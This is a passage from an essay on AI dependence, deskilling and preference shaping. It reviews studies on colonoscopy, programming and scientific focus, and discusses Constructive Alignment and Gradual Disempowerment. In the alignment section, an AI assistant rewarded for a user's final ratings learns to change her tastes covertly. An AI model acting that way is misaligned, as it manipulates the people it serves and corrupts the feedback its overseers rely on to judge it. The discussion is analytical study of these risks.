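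*Impact of Generative AI-assisted programming on the computational thinking* found more mixed results. High-school students who programmed with AI improved more than conventionally taught students at designing algorithms and breaking problems into parts. Only the conventionally taught students improved significantly at recognising patterns and evaluating solutions, although the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. If that difference is real, it matters here because people must evaluate solutions to judge a machine's work.

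### Two patients each

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the three months or so before AI was introduced with the three months after.

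| Examinations | Number | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before. Given the sample size, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

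Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the endoscopists noticed the decline, but doing so would have been difficult for them. In the later period, each endoscopist performed about 34 examinations without AI on average, so a fall of six percentage points meant finding adenomas in about two fewer patients. The decline came to light because the centres kept records and someone compared them.

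Endoscopists did at least as well before AI arrived as they later did with it. On their own, the bottom two rows of the table would make AI look helpful, since endoscopists found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more patients with it than without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because the unaided examinations in those trials were already worse than usual. If so, the trials' baseline had shifted, much as it did for young fishers.

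The decline may have other explanations. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which left them with spare capacity. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as we would expect if those centres had just had an unusually good few months. And the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

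*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no decline. It followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI held steady. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better even when working without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. This is good evidence against an inevitable decline among experienced doctors. But the researchers left out patients whom novices had examined, and novices have the most to lose if they never practise alone. Doctors in both studies also continued to do some examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who stop doing so altogether.

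People can fail to notice improvements too. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of American veterans' hospitals in which detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. Yet 40 percent of the endoscopists who answered a survey at the hospitals with AI noticed no effect on their own detection rate. Some may have been right about themselves, but finding adenomas in one more patient out of every 24 is as hard to notice as missing them in two. So people who don't notice that a skill has declined may just be bad at noticing small changes in how often something happens, rather than deceiving themselves as the fox did.

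An editorial published with the American study warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it. For patients, though, the benefits may outweigh that risk. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes a comparison of more than 1.5 million patients from 2015–2019 with as many from 2022–2025. Doctors found more adenomas in the later group, and fewer cancers appeared between examinations. Other things also changed between those periods, but if AI caused even part of the improvement, few patients would give it up to preserve their doctors' skills.

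### Topics that fewer scientists study

A loss can also be spread across so many people that no one can feel it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such a loss in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out about 311,000 papers whose authors had used AI.

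To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, they had another program turn each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar topics lie close together. They then took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. For *n* papers at positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the centre *c* is the average position, and the "knowledge extent" is

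KE = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖.

The typical extent was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less, which suggests that their authors engaged less with each other's work. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Each seems to benefit, so none has much reason to complain about the narrower range. Hao and colleagues found that AI work clusters where data are plentiful, and they worry about questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began.

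The 4.63 percent is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, so science as a whole has not necessarily shrunk by that amount. Scientists were still studying the other topics, because more than 99 percent of the papers did not use AI. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference.

One AI system seems to have had the opposite effect. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, so the older skill survived. These results may be compatible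 with the earlier finding, because if AI draws scientists towards plentiful data, a system that supplies data about neglected proteins will draw them towards those proteins.

All this evidence concerns months or years within people's careers, not generations. The Turkish pupils sat their exam straight after practising, and the longest study of unaided endoscopists lasted three years. Hao and colleagues studied papers spanning 45 years, but did not compare scientists who grew up with AI to those who grew up without it. The studies make it plausible that people could lose a skill without noticing, but they don't show whether those people's grandchildren would want it back.

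### When the supplier also shapes the taste

Unlike a plastic tree, an AI system can record how someone reacts to what it offers, offer something slightly different, and in time change what that person likes. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that this undermines the usual aim of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Researchers usually treat a person's preferences as a fixed target, but if the system helps form those preferences, it also helps produce the evidence that it has satisfied them.

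Suppose an assistant plans a woman's weekends for a year, and she rates them out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| What the assistant does | Rating by the tastes she began with | Rating by the tastes she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Finds outings that suit her | 7 | 7 |
| Gets her to prefer outings that are easy to arrange | 5 | 9 |

If designers reward an AI assistant for the ratings a user gives it at the end of the year, it will learn to change her tastes, even if nobody intends this. She will be more satisfied than if it had found what she originally wanted.

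Kanwal and Tran express the point in mathematical terms. At time *t*, the world is in state *xₜ*, and the person has preferences *θₜ* and beliefs *bₜ*. The system takes an action *aₜ*, and its designers determine how it presents things, *mₜ*. Together these give the probabilities of what comes next:

(*xₜ₊₁*, *θₜ₊₁*, *bₜ₊₁*) ~ P(· | *xₜ*, *θₜ*, *bₜ*, *aₜ*, *mₜ*).

In the usual approach, *θ* stays fixed, so a system can satisfy someone better only by changing the world or learning more about her. Here the system can also change *θ*.

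Kanwal and Tran consider such influence unavoidable, so they propose limiting it rather than forbidding it. One limit is that the person should endorse the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This would protect someone who comes to regret what an assistant did to her, but not the woman in the table, who gives her year a 9, or pupils whose ministry has taught them to approve of their own education. Protecting them depends on Kanwal and Tran's other limits, such as those on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs.

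They also discuss a stricter test from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Under that test, the hospitals could not have replaced their physicians, since the change was four points worse by the older population's preferences. But doing nothing always passes, and the test would also stop a tutor from teaching a bored child to love the violin if the child would rather have been left alone.

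In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers the same problem for a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Ruan warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". An assistant might faithfully pursue the goal someone gave it while making her less and less able to reconsider that goal. Ruan therefore judges an economy by what people are able to do and be, including whether they can refuse a system, leave it and change their minds. A subjective welfarist would object that this standard, like Nussbaum's list, assumes some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The welfarist would count the 9 if the woman really enjoys her new weekends.

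Advertisers, schools and television companies have long shaped the tastes they served, and Tribe said much the same of planners in 1974. But a television company shows everyone in a village the same programme, whereas an AI system can try something on one person, measure the response and adjust within minutes. Elster doubted that rulers could produce contentment on purpose, partly because they would not know how. A system that learns by trial and error can find a method that works without any understanding of why it works. The person may not understand it either, and if the method would fail once she did, it is a covert influence in Colburn's sense.

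So far, the evidence that such systems can influence people is better than the evidence that they have changed what people deeply want. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment that altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and very slightly changed the emotions those users expressed. They also cite research suggesting that recommendation systems make users' choices more alike without making users more satisfied.

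AI seems most distinctive in how many roles one system could combine. The same system could provide the granddaughter's medical care, influence what she expects from that care, record how satisfied she is, and answer her if she asked whether people had ever done things differently. The girls in Indian villages could see a woman leading their council, but the granddaughter might see comparable examples only if the system showed them to her.

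### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have less power to make them do it. Losses in one area can hasten losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-made entertainment and news influence what voters ask for.

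The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere, and on governments responding mainly to who is useful to them. The second assumption is open to doubt, since democracies look after pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners have votes, savings and working relatives, and we don't know how well these would protect people if hardly anyone's work were needed.

Dependence on AI matters to the objection about contented successors mainly because their contentment may not last. People who can't govern without AI, or check its work, get what they want only while it continues to serve them. If the chance of a serious failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years is about 40 percent. After such a failure, citizens who had rated their world at 8 would badly want competent officials and have none. A subjective welfarist can accept this argument because it relies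 on what those citizens would want when the system failed. But it may justify keeping only enough trained people for an emergency, and it gives no reason to preserve a skill that nobody would need in one.

### What people might gain, and what they could look up

AI may also give people options they never had. A patient who lives far from any specialist can have her scan read by a machine, and a pupil whose parents can't afford a tutor can get good hints from a program. The same system can therefore give patients new options even as it limits what their physicians can do. There are many more patients than physicians, so it would be a mistake to judge an AI-dependent world mainly by what experts have lost.

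Many lost skills are also no cause for regret. Engineers once calculated with slide rules, and clerks took dictation in shorthand. Few people can do either now, and hardly anyone thinks they are worse off for it. The replacements do what people valued the old skills for, and anyone curious can learn either skill from a book in a few weeks or months. A calculator's results are also easy to check by hand. Diagnosing without a machine is different in at least two respects, because it takes years to learn and patients can't easily check a machine's diagnosis. It is harder to say whether the machine provides everything people valued, since some physicians valued the work itself.

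The granddaughter would have far better records than the young fishers on the Yangtze, who depended on what old men happened to tell them. Hospitals could keep films of physicians at work, their notes on difficult cases and figures on how often they were right. An AI tutor that gave hints but not answers might help to train new physicians after the last of the old ones had died. If so, AI could make some losses easier to reverse than any in the past.

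Records help only people who think to look for them. A film can show someone how a physician pressed on a patient's abdomen, but not what the physician felt. People would also probably search the records by asking an AI system, and what they found would depend on which films it returned.
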